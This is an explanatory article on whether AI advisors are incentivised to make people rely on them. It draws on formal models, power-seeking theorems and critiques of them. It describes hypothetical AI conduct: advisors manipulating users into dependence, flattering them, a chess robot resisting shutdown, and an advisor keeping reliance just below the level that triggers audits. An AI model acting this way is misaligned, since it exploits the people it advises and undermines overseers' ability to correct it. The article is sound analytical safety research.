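# Do AI Advisors Have an Incentive to Make People Rely on Them?

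## What it means for an advisor to seek reliance

An AI advisor is a system that can affect the world only by sending messages to a person, who then decides and acts. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes someone who starts by asking an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so the person stops checking it. A year later, they follow the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. Their goals are the same as before, but more of their driving depends on the advice.

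Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, ask whether an advisor can have an incentive to bring about that change. An advisor affects events only as far as people follow its advice. An advisor built or trained to bring about certain outcomes may therefore have a reason to make people rely on it more, whatever those outcomes are. Some writers consider this a form of power-seeking. Others doubt that the argument works, or that it applies to current systems.

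### Following, trusting, depending and control

The directions case combines several things that can occur separately, including following advice and trusting the advisor. A driver follows the assistant by turning where it said to turn. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. A driver may trust the assistant and still not use it, because typing in the address would take longer than the directions would save. Another may doubt the assistant but follow it anyway, because it is night in a strange city and they have no other plan.

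Dependence concerns what a person could still do without the assistant, and people may misjudge this about themselves. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal how often they used GPS and how dependent on it they felt. Drivers who felt more dependent rated their own sense of direction lower (a correlation of −0.58), but frequency of use was unrelated to that rating (−0.01). When 13 of the drivers returned three years later, their scores for GPS use had risen by 5.5 points on average, but their feeling of dependence had not risen detectably. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more steeply on three of eleven navigation measures, including drawing a map of a virtual maze from memory. On the other eight, the link was not statistically clear. The follow-up sample was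 very small, and nobody assigned the drivers to use GPS or go without it. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, still found little research on how using such aids relates to finding one's way unaided. The Montreal study is weak evidence that GPS erodes skill, but it gives a reason to measure dependence separately from how dependent people feel.

An advisor's control is how far its messages can make events differ from what would have happened without the advisor. An advisor can have a lot of control without using any. If an assistant always recommends the road the driver would have taken anyway, it changes nothing, even if the driver obeys every instruction. But the same driver would end up somewhere else if the assistant's messages changed.

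### Measuring reliance

The reliance share, written ε, is the fraction of a person's decisions that follow the advice; Oberman calls it the influence coefficient. In Oberman's model, the person does what the advisor's message directs with probability ε and otherwise makes the unaided choice, which is what they would do without the advice. At ε = 0 the messages have no effect, and at ε = 1 the advisor fully determines what the person does. The model leaves out a common response between following and ignoring, which is to treat the advice as information. A driver whose assistant recommends leaving the motorway may infer that there is traffic ahead and pick some other road.

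*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from what the person would have chosen alone. Counting every agreement would overstate reliance, because the person and the AI would often have agreed anyway. Suppose a driver and a navigation assistant would choose the same turn at 70 out of 100 junctions, and the driver follows the assistant at 24 of the other 30. The driver's turns match the directions at 94 junctions, but the reliance level is 24/30, or 0.8.

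A high share is not a fault in itself. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, used "misuse" only for overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a system or to make biased decisions. They called the neglect of automation "disuse", which false alarms commonly cause. Lee and See describe trust as well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

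Guo and colleagues quantify that standard. They define the appropriate level of reliance as how much an ideally rational decision-maker would rely on the AI after seeing the case and both recommendations. Relying on the AI more than this is over-reliance, and relying on it less is under-reliance. The appropriate level can be high. In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little from the participants' judgement.

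Two people with the same reliance share can also fare quite differently if one is better at choosing when to follow the advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The reliance share is therefore a poor measure of how well advice serves someone. It measures how much of what the person does passes through the advisor, which is the quantity the argument about incentives depends on.

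### Outcomes, rewards and the discount factor

Two assistants can give a driver identical directions for different reasons. One is designed to select messages only for the quality of the present answer. The other is an outcome-optimizing advisor, meaning that its planning or training also selects messages for their effects on later events, such as whether the driver asks again tomorrow. Such an advisor can have an instrumental incentive, which is a reason to bring something about because it helps with a further goal. An instrumental incentive is convergent if it would help with most goals, as getting money helps with most human plans. Reliance-seeking is choosing messages because they raise future reliance. These terms describe which messages the planning or training favours and why, without implying that the system feels or craves anything.

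Much of the formal work uses the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a series of decisions. In each round the world is in some state, and a decision-maker picks an action. The state and the action together determine a numerical reward and the probabilities of the next state, regardless of how the world reached its present state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward in the next round counts relative to one in this round. A reward of 1 is worth γ if it comes next round and γ² if it comes the round after. The best policy is the one with the largest expected total of these discounted rewards.

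The driver is the decision-maker and is in one of two states, knowing the way to work or not knowing it. Each morning the driver chooses between two actions, following the assistant or driving without it. Following the assistant always earns 8 and leaves the state unchanged. Driving without it earns 5 if the driver doesn't know the way, but from the next morning on the driver knows the way and can earn 9 a day by driving without the assistant.

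With γ = 0.5, a driver who starts out not knowing the way does better to follow the assistant every day, for a total of 16 against 14 for learning the way. With γ = 0.9, learning the way is better, with a total of 86 against 80. The roads and rewards are the same in both cases, but the higher γ gives future rewards enough weight to make up for the one bad morning it takes to learn the way. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of rounds that matter: 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9, and 100 at γ = 0.99.

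To study an advisor, we treat it as the decision-maker. Its actions are messages, the state includes the person's reliance share, and the reward is set by the designers or the training process. A cultivating message, the counterpart of the driver's bad morning, raises future reliance but usually makes the present answer somewhat worse.

### The freedom to ignore advice

People who worry about very capable AI have long looked for a form of it that could be useful without being able to act. LessWrong's reference entry *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle" for a system that only answers questions. The argument is that harm requires action, and an oracle has no motors or accounts to act with, so whatever its goals, a person can refuse to act on any of its answers.

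In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach, and discussed the danger that the oracle might manipulate the people around it. Still, the person's veto gave the proposal much of its appeal.

Oberman objects that being "free to ignore it" is a property of a single exchange, whereas safety has to hold over a relationship. In the model each message can move the reliance share, according to the rule

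ε (next round) = (1 − δ) ε + η (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε is the room left to grow, so the same message adds less when the person already defers most of the time.

Oberman uses an η of 0.01 in a worked example. At that value, with no fading, a person who begins by ignoring the advisor entirely follows it in 1 percent of decisions after the first message and about 97 percent after a year of daily messages of the same strength. If the fading rate is also 0.01, the share levels off at one half. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has estimated them for a real assistant, and Oberman calls the rule a deliberate caricature. Still, the arithmetic shows why inspecting one message, or one day, reveals little about where the share will end up.

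To use the veto well, the driver also needs an alternative to the assistant's route. On the first day, the driver has a route in mind and can compare it with the one on the screen. A year later, the driver can still overrule the assistant but no longer has another route in mind. Lee and See recount how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground, although the crew could have intervened at any time.

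### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People may come to rely on advisors, advisors may gain from that reliance, and advisors may act in order to make people rely on them. These are separate claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The claim that people come to rely on advisors is about people. The directions case and the GPS study support this claim but neither of the others. Reliance on satellite navigation rose, but the unit computes a route from a map, and nothing in Dahmani and Bohbot's results suggests that it picks turns to keep the driver coming back. Oberman likewise separates the loss of skill through disuse from the advisor's incentive, because skills can fade without one.

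Whether advisors gain when people rely on them depends on what the advisors are rewarded for. If they are rewarded for the accuracy of the present answer, a user's greater reliance doesn't increase the reward. If they are rewarded for users' approval, it may well do so. Oberman assumes that it does, reasoning that a user who already defers to the advisor second-guesses the same answer less and rates it higher. This assumption is plausible, but it is built into the model rather than derived from it.

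The claim that advisors act in order to be relied on is the most demanding of these claims, because it is about why a system sends the messages it sends. An advisor seeks reliance if it would have sent something else had future reliance been worth nothing to it. An advisor can gain from reliance without seeking it, for instance if developers trained it one answer at a time, so that users' later habits never counted in the training. Observed behaviour can also mislead. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, might build reliance, but training on ratings of single answers could produce sycophancy even if later reliance played no part.

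Much of the disagreement about advisors is over which of these claims the arguments support. Some argue that the incentive is general because nearly any outcome is easier to bring about through people who follow advice, so nearly any advisor that optimizes for outcomes has a reason to increase reliance. Critics reply that the power-seeking theorems do not show this. The theorems prove that for most goals in some class, the best policy keeps more options open, but critics object that "most" depends on an assumption about how goals are distributed. Oberman accepts that objection and argues from a single narrow reward, users' approval.

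Another objection, which does not dispute the mathematics, is that present-day advisors are too short-sighted for the incentive to matter, because developers train them for the present response or a short episode. A further view is that reliance earned by good advice is harmless, since a driver who follows an assistant with better information about the roads has made a sensible choice. Someone could accept parts of all four positions and think that the incentive exists in an assistant that remembers its users for years but not in one that starts afresh with every conversation.

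## The argument that being relied on is a form of power

### Instrumental goals, from chess robots to oracles

The idea that advisors have a reason to increase reliance grew out of an older argument about AI systems in general. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he illustrated this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Two tendencies follow from that goal without anyone programming them. The robot has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it would then play no more games. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal, including chess.

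In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve their final ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was cautious about predicting a very capable system's final goals, but he thought people could predict some of the means it would use.

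An advisor cannot gather matter or energy itself, but it can use people who act on its messages. This is why Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom already brought up manipulation in their 2012 paper on oracles.

In the short reference note *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky argues that any system that must interact with users to reach a goal has, by default, an instrumental incentive to "optimize" them, meaning to change them in ways that make the goal easier to reach. For example, a system that developers have aligned well enough to take instructions will, by default, forecast more success when users give it easier instructions, so it has a reason to steer them towards easy requests. For an advisor, the counterpart of an easy instruction is a user who readily follows advice.

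*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, describes Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments as intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. The version of the argument that applies to advisors is simple enough to write out in full.

### The argument in steps

It has four premises:

1. Planning or training selects the advisor's messages for their effects on outcomes.
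2. Advice affects outcomes only as far as the person follows it.
3. Messages can change how far the person follows later advice.
4. The advisor can recommend anything the person would have done anyway.

The conclusion is that, whatever the advisor's goal, more reliance is at least as good for the advisor as less. More reliance is better when the goal requires the person to do something they would not do on their own.

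Suppose a city tunes a navigation assistant to keep cars off an old bridge, and a driver can get to work over the bridge or by the ring road. If the driver would take the ring road anyway, the assistant can recommend it without any effect on its goal. If the driver would have taken the bridge, the assistant achieves its goal only if the driver follows its advice. A driver who follows the advice more often therefore sometimes helps with the goal and never hinders it. The incentive is convergent because the opposite goal would also create it. An assistant tuned to put more cars on the bridge would recommend the other road but would benefit from a compliant driver in the same way.

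Extra reliance doesn't harm the advisor because the advisor can recommend what the driver would have done anyway. Without that ability, a compliant driver might do something that works against the advisor's goal. The premise that messages affect later reliance is needed for a different reason. Reliance could be valuable to an advisor that couldn't change it, just as sunshine is valuable to a farmer. Its value gives the advisor a reason to send some messages rather than others only if messages can raise reliance.

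### Oberman's proof

Oberman turns this reasoning into a theorem about a Markov decision process. If x is the current situation and m is the advisor's message, the probabilities of what happens next are

(1 − ε) T₀(x) + ε D(x, m).

Here T₀(x) gives the probabilities when the person makes the unaided choice, and D(x, m) gives them when the person follows the message.

An assumption called Echo formalizes the premise that the advisor can recommend anything the person would have done. For every situation and every action open to the person, some message, or random mixture of messages, must recommend that action and lead to the same probabilities of what happens next as if the person had taken it unprompted. "Carry on as you were" is one such message. Echo also allows messages to bring about things that no unaided action would, as when turn-by-turn directions lead a driver along a route they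 could never have found alone.

Given Echo, Oberman's Lemma 1 states that as ε rises, the range of things the advisor can bring about never shrinks, and what the person can guarantee never improves. The proof of both parts shows that an advisor with more reliance can imitate one with less. Take one assistant that its driver follows in 20 percent of decisions and another that its driver follows in 50 percent. The second assistant can reproduce the effects of the first as follows:

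1. In 40 percent of rounds, picked at random, it sends the message that the first assistant would have sent. It uses 40 percent because 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.
2. In the other 60 percent, it echoes the driver's own choice.
3. The driver follows half of the messages of each kind. So 20 percent of all decisions follow a message of the first assistant's, 30 percent follow an echo, and 50 percent are unaided.
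4. Following an echo has the same result as deciding unaided. The driver's own plan therefore governs 80 percent of decisions, exactly as it does with the first assistant.

The second assistant can bring about anything the first can, and it can also use the 30 percent it spent on echoes for something else. Therefore, any measure of the advisor's power that never falls when the advisor gains options cannot fall as reliance grows. The largest shift in probabilities that the advisor can cause in a single round is proportional to ε.

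For the person, the lemma concerns the guaranteed value, which is the best result they can secure whatever the advisor says. Oberman defines this value through a game in which the person picks a rule for acting, and an imaginary opponent then picks the advisor's messages to make the result as bad as possible by the person's own standards. When the reliance share is 0.5, the opponent can use the same four steps to reproduce the strategy that does the most harm at 0.2. The guaranteed value at 0.5 therefore can't be higher than at 0.2, and it is lower if the opponent can use the extra messages to do more harm.

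In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without an advisor, they always choose the hard task. If an advisor always recommends the easy one, they average 1 − ε per round, where ε is the reliance share. The guarantee therefore falls from 0.8 when ε is 0.2 to 0.5 when ε is 0.5.

A low reliance share limits the damage, but the limit can be weak. Oberman proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the person's total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and a reliance share ε of 5 percent, the bound is 5, while the maximum total reward is 10. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a loss of half the maximum when an advisor redirects one decision in twenty, because each redirected decision can affect all later rounds. With γ = 0.99 and the same reliance share, the bound is 500 and the maximum is 100, so the bound doesn't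 rule out any possible loss.

The lemma holds for every goal and, unlike the power-seeking theorems, needs no assumption about how goals are distributed. But because it is so general, it proves only that being relied on is at least as good as not being relied on. For some goals the gain from reliance is zero, and Oberman makes no claim about how many goals have a positive gain.

Oberman also shows that without Echo, more reliance can work against the advisor. Suppose action A serves the advisor's goal better than action B, but the advisor can only say "do B". Each increase in reliance then makes the person less likely to choose A. The assistant in the bridge example would be in this position if its map didn't show the ring road. A driver who takes the ring road on 60 percent of mornings when left alone would take it on 48 percent at a reliance share of 0.2, and on 18 percent at 0.7. The assistant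 would do best if drivers ignored it. The problem would disappear if it could stay silent, because silence leaves drivers to their own choice and so works as an echo.

Oberman considers Echo realistic for language models, which can produce any text up to some length. A deployed model may be more limited. If its developers have trained it never to endorse some choice, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, it can't echo a user who would have made that choice. But it can usually decline to comment, which leaves the user to decide unaided.

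### How much the advisor gains

The size of the gain depends on how often the person would have done what the advisor's goal favours anyway. Suppose they would do it unaided with probability h. With probability 1 − ε they decide unaided and pick the favoured option with probability h, and with probability ε they follow the advice and pick it for certain. In total, the favoured option happens with probability

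(1 − ε)h + ε.

| Probability of the favoured option unaided (h) | With ε = 0.2 | With ε = 0.7 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.680 | 0.880 | 0.200 |
| 0.98 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.010 |

If the reliance share rises from 0.2 to 0.7, a driver who would take the ring road on 60 percent of mornings unaided will take it on 20 more mornings in every 100, while one who would take it on 98 percent will take it on only one more. The formula can also be written h + ε(1 − h), so each unit of reliance is worth 1 − h to the advisor. The gain shrinks towards zero as the person's unaided choices approach those the advisor's goal favours.

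The formula assumes that whether people follow the advice is independent of what they would have chosen. But users may follow advice mainly when they already agree with it, in which case ε overstates the advisor's gain. Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance avoids this problem because it excludes cases where the user and the advisor would have agreed anyway. For the driver at the 100 junctions, h is 0.7 and the reliance level is 0.8. Replacing ε with 0.8 gives 0.94, the share of junctions where the driver's turns match the directions.

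h may be low because the driver prefers the bridge, or because the driver wants to avoid it but doesn't know that the ring road exists. The advisor gains equally from reliance in both cases, although only the first involves a conflict with what the driver wants. So the argument requires only that the person, left alone, would often do something other than what the advisor's goal favours. The advisor doesn't have to be hostile, or even disagree with the person.

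A gain of one decision in a hundred may be too small to make building reliance worthwhile for the advisor. It could still matter in total, since an assistant that guided a million journeys a day would redirect 10,000 more of them.

### Where the premises can fail

Whether planning or training selects an assistant's messages for their effects on later events is an empirical question about each system. Even where it does, "any goal" needs qualifying, because Lemma 1 covers goals about what the person does and what happens as a result, but a goal can also concern who makes the decisions. For example, a tutoring system optimized to produce pupils who can work without it does worse at that goal if they keep asking it for answers.

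The imitation proof also assumes that nothing else responds to the reliance share itself. An assistant with many followers can copy the effects of one with few, but regulators and journalists may still look harder at it. Suppose that with a reliance share of 0.7 the assistant risks an audit that would end the driver's reliance, and that with a share of 0.2 it risks nothing. If the driver would take the ring road on 60 percent of mornings unaided, the probability that the driver takes it is 0.68 with the lower share. With the higher share, it is 0.88 without an audit and 0.6 after one. The higher share is therefore still better for the assistant unless the chance of an audit is above about 71 percent. If an audit would lead the developer to withdraw the assistant from every driver, a much lower chance would be enough to deter it from the higher share. But an advisor that took audits into account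 would have a reason to keep reliance just under the level that attracts them, which could still be high.

Blame can reverse the conclusion more directly. A driver who picks a road unaided and gets stuck in traffic has nobody to complain to. If the assistant recommends that same road, the traffic is equally bad but the assistant gets the complaint. Recommending the road the driver would have picked anyway then no longer has the same value to the advisor as leaving the driver to choose unaided. An advisor penalized for complaints could do better with less reliance, or with reliance only on the questions it answers well. Oberman's own model of approval makes the opposite assumption, that people who already defer rate the same answer higher. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between medical advice and film recommendations.

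Messages can plausibly raise later reliance, but reliance also responds to the quality of advice. Oberman deliberately leaves quality out of the model, where reliance depends on how strongly messages cultivate it, because the aim is a guarantee that holds however good or bad the advice is. Real users abandon systems that perform badly, as Parasuraman and Riley found with alarms that go off too often. If every self-serving recommendation reduced users' trust in an advisor, the advisor could not use its influence without losing some of it. This protection would be incomplete, though, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person already planned to do. An assistant could praise a driver's judgement every morning and recommend the usual road, and a check only for changes in the driver's route would not detect the attempt to build reliance.

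A machine that can influence how much people trust it doesn't always benefit from more reliance. Oberman cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which robots planned around a human partner's trust. The study found that maximizing trust was not always optimal. The robots optimized for team performance, which falls when a partner trusts a robot with a task it does badly. A robot with no way to hand the task back would be in much the same position as the advisor that can only say "do B".

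The premises are hardest to defend when a person treats the advice as information and forms a different plan, a response that Oberman's model leaves out. If an assistant's advice to "take the ring road" leads a driver to work from home, it has kept a car off the bridge even though the driver didn't follow it. So it isn't true of real people that advice affects outcomes only as far as they follow it. Guo and colleagues, for instance, use as their benchmark a person who optimally combines the information in their own prediction and the AI's recommendation. Such a person uses the advice in every decision, even when they reject it.

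This adds a way of influencing people that the reliance share doesn't measure, so it doesn't make the advisor harmless. But it does limit what Oberman has proved. The imitation argument works only if an echo leaves the person's own plans unchanged, and a driver who reads "carry on" may take it as a sign that the bridge is clear. Oberman shows that, at every level of reliance, people who use messages in forming their own plans can guarantee themselves at least as much as people who don't. The two guarantees are equal at ε = 0, where messages change nothing, and at ε = 1, where the person's own plans never take effect. So even for people who use the messages, the guarantee is never higher under full reliance than under none. Whether it falls steadily in between is an open question.

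### What kind of power this is

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that one person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do something they otherwise would not do. A policeman has power over drivers if he makes them turn when most would have gone straight. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would keep to the right anyway.

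Dahl measured one person's power over another as the chance that the second person does something if the first acts, minus the chance if the first doesn't. In his example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a professor's threat to fail him would raise it to 99 in 100. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading is therefore 0.98. If mentioning the book leaves the chance at 1 in 100, mentioning it gives the professor no power.

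When an advisor recommends its favoured option, Dahl's measure is the probability that the person chooses that option with advice minus the probability without it, or ε(1 − h). For a driver with h = 0.6, this is 0.08 at a reliance share of 0.2 and 0.28 at 0.7. Oberman describes the model's definition of the advisor's power as Dahl's definition in mathematical form, with ε as the extent of the power. For a particular option, ε equals Dahl's measure only when the person would never choose that option unaided.

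Dahl's measure of power doesn't count mere agreement. He worried about a senator who always guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. This "chameleon" would rank among the most powerful senators if judged by voting records alone, while influencing nobody. An advisor that only echoes its users is in the same position, even if it has a lot of control that it isn't using. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2012) discusses a proposal to call it luck, rather than power, when people get what they want without trying. On that view, an advisor whose users would nearly always do what its goal favours is mostly lucky.

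Power in this sense does not require intention. It can also be negative, as when a son reliably goes swimming because his father asked him to stay home and mow the lawn. A driver who distrusts the city and always does the opposite of what the assistant recommends has a reliance share of zero, but an assistant that predicted this could always keep the driver off the bridge by recommending it.

So by Dahl's definition, being relied on gives an advisor power whenever the person would sometimes choose differently unaided. But calling it power blurs distinctions that matter for advice. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably for convenience, and he granted that the distinctions between them matter for many other purposes. An advisor has only its messages, and it loses its influence if people stop following them. The professor, by contrast, can carry out a threat to fail a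 student who objects, and Omohundro's chess robot would keep the energy and matter it had acquired even if everyone objected.

The word "power" can also suggest more breadth than the argument supports. Dahl thought that stating that one party has power over another is not very informative without specifying what the power rests on, how the party exercises it, how much there is and which responses it covers. A driver who follows all of an assistant's directions may ignore its views on politics. Oberman acknowledges that a single number hides how compliance differs for each kind of decision. Money and computing power can serve many unrelated goals, but reliance on directions is useful mainly for goals that depend on where people drive.

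Dahl's measure can also understate an advisor's effect, because its baseline is what the person would otherwise do, and advice can change that. Suppose that after a year of advice the driver comes to prefer the ring road, and h rises from 0.6 to 0.98. At a reliance share of 0.7, Dahl's measure falls from 0.28 to 0.014, although the driver now takes the ring road on 99.4 percent of mornings instead of 88 percent. Measured against what the driver would have done before the advice began, the advisor's effect has grown to 0.394. Oberman always compares against the person as they were at the start, so the advisor's power doesn't falsely appear to shrink. But messages in the model can't change what a person wants, and Oberman leaves that kind of influence to future work.

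## What the power-seeking theorems show about advisors

Oberman's lemma doesn't show how many goals are better served when people rely on the advisor. According to the power-seeking theorems, most goals favour keeping options open. How far this supports the argument about advisors depends on what "most" means.

### How the theorem counts goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the result on which most of the later theorems build. They work with Markov decision processes that have finitely many states, and they study only the best, or optimal, policies. By power they mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power a state gives, they draw reward functions at random from some distribution, work out how well the best policy for each would do from that state, and average the results:

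POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward achievable from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which no later choice can change. The factor in front converts the total into an average per round.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A state that the system can't leave then has a POWER of 1/2. If the system can choose between two states and stay in either permanently, its POWER is 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

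These figures depend on the distribution. If the only goal in it is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a statement that holds for any starting distribution. They take a reward function and consider all its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose one position offers a copy of everything another offers, and something more. Whenever a reward function makes the smaller position better, swapping the rewards of matching states produces a permutation that makes the larger position better. "Most reward functions" means that for every reward function, at least as many permutations favour the larger position as favour the smaller one.

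Turner and colleagues apply a version of this to shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. For most reward functions, a policy that maximizes long-run average reward therefore avoids immediate death, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

### An assistant with four roads

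Suppose a driver can take any of four roads to work: the old bridge, the ring road, a tunnel or a river road. An AI assistant recommends one, and its goal gives each road a value and depends on nothing else. Without advice, the driver always takes the bridge. An assistant that the driver ignores gets the bridge's value whatever it recommends, while one that the driver always follows can bring about any of the four roads.

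Any four different values can be assigned to the four roads in 24 ways, each of which is a different goal. Six of these goals put the highest value on the bridge, so reliance makes no difference, because the assistant would recommend the bridge anyway. Under the other 18, the assistant does strictly better if the driver follows its recommendation. Reliance is therefore strictly better for the assistant under three quarters of the goals and worse under none.

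If the values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, an ignored assistant gets 0.5 on average. An assistant that the driver always follows gets the largest of four such numbers, which averages 0.8. If the driver then stays on the chosen road, these averages are also the POWER of the two positions at any discount factor. With a reliance share of ε, the average is 0.5 + 0.3ε, which is 0.56 when ε is 0.2 and 0.71 when ε is 0.7.

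Comparing having reliance with not having it leaves out what an advisor gives up to build it. Turner and colleagues show that such sacrifices can reverse the result. In one of their examples, an action leads to a state with more POWER than the alternative (3/4 versus 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest. A message that builds reliance by giving a worse answer today could be such a detour.

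### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal. An assistant that can't tell which road serves its goal, and so recommends one at random, averages 0.5 whether or not the driver follows its recommendation. If it can assess only the bridge and the ring road, full reliance raises its average to 2/3 instead of 0.8. Turner and colleagues make a similar point with a lottery. Some policy would pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They therefore also define a version of POWER that counts only the policies a system can find.

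Small errors matter less, because *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that extends POWER-seeking from optimal policies to nearly optimal ones. In the example, an assistant that always comes within 0.1 of the best result still averages at least 0.7 when the driver follows its advice, compared with 0.5 when the driver doesn't.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that a decision-maker be optimal. They ask instead whether it is retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter, such as its objective, can redirect it from one outcome to another. One of their examples is a rule that does no planning. It reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks option A if the number is 1 and option B otherwise, so it picks B for five of the six settings. A "stubborn" rule that picks A regardless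 of the number is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that, for most parameter settings, retargetable decision-makers end up in the larger set of outcomes.

If developers can make an assistant steer drivers to any of the four roads by changing its training objective, three of the four objectives produce an assistant that depends on the driver following it. A unit that always displays the shortest route, whatever objective the developers supply, has no such tendency. Because the result depends on whether changing the objective changes the advice, it can apply even to a trained advisor that plans badly or not at all. But the result describes how many possible objectives have this effect, and developers don't choose objectives at random.

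Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend this work to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that these theorems assume the system maximizes a discounted sum of rewards or has been trained to do so. Training also matters because it gives developers information about the system's goal. Suppose they know from training that an assistant values the bridge at 0.9, but know nothing about how it values the other three roads. The chance that it values at least one of those roads more than the bridge is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If they know instead that it values the bridge at 0.5, the chance is about 88 percent. The figure of three quarters applies when developers know nothing about the assistant's values.

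### When developers favour the default

Suppose developers want assistants to respect drivers' habits, and mostly succeed. In nine out of ten assistants, the bridge has a value of 1 and the other roads have random values. In the tenth, all four values are random, as before. The table compares this case with the original one and with a case where developers favour the ring road in the same way.

| Goals | Reliance strictly better for | Average value if ignored | Average value if followed |
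|---|---|---|---|
| All values random | 75% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Nine in ten favour the bridge | 7.5% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Nine in ten favour the ring road | 97.5% | 0.50 | 0.98 |

When most assistants favour the bridge, reliance still never hurts an assistant, but it helps only 7.5 percent of them, and the average gain falls from 0.3 to 0.03. The theorem remains true because permuting the roads gives four versions of the distribution, one for each road that developers might have favoured, and in three of them nearly every assistant gains from reliance. The theorem gives all four versions equal weight, although the developers are building only the one that favours the bridge. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be likelier than others. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward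 harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops this into an objection. He had already criticized the theorems in a 2024 working paper, *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*. He calls permutations of a system's values "motivationally inert" because the system acts only on the values it has. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber's values, but that doesn't show he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making any crime more likely.

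This objection undermines the figure of three quarters. If training reliably produces assistants that favour drivers' usual roads, we should expect a given assistant to do so. The objection does not affect the claim that reliance never hurts, since that holds for each goal separately and involves no permutations. The objection also depends on how well training works. Thorstad accepts that some errors in specifying goals will escape detection, but argues that nobody has shown they would be large enough to cause a catastrophe. Much smaller errors would matter here, because an assistant that values the ring road even slightly more than the bridge gains a little from a driver who follows its advice.

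### What counts as one outcome

Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges the method of counting states. Under that method, most goals favour avoiding shutdown because it is a single state. Suppose developers replace it with a large network of harmless states, which the system can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either developers could remove the danger by adding such a network, or a sophisticated system would treat counting sheep there as much the same as being shut down. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, but points out that it gives up the method of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

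The figure of three quarters has the same weakness. For the same set of roads, someone who counts the other three as one outcome, "not the bridge", gets one half, while someone who distinguishes ten departure times on each of those three, but none on the bridge, gets 30/31.

Reliance never hurts the assistant, however the outcomes are described, because by Echo an assistant that the driver follows can still recommend the bridge. This result would fail if being ignored gave the assistant something that reliance took away. Suppose an ignored assistant could spend the day on any of a thousand harmless puzzles, but had to give them up once the driver began to follow it. With random values, being ignored would be better for more than 99 percent of goals. Nobody should expect real assistants to behave this way, but the example shows that counting outcomes predicts little until someone specifies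 which differences between outcomes matter to the system.

### Why a useful thing may go unpursued

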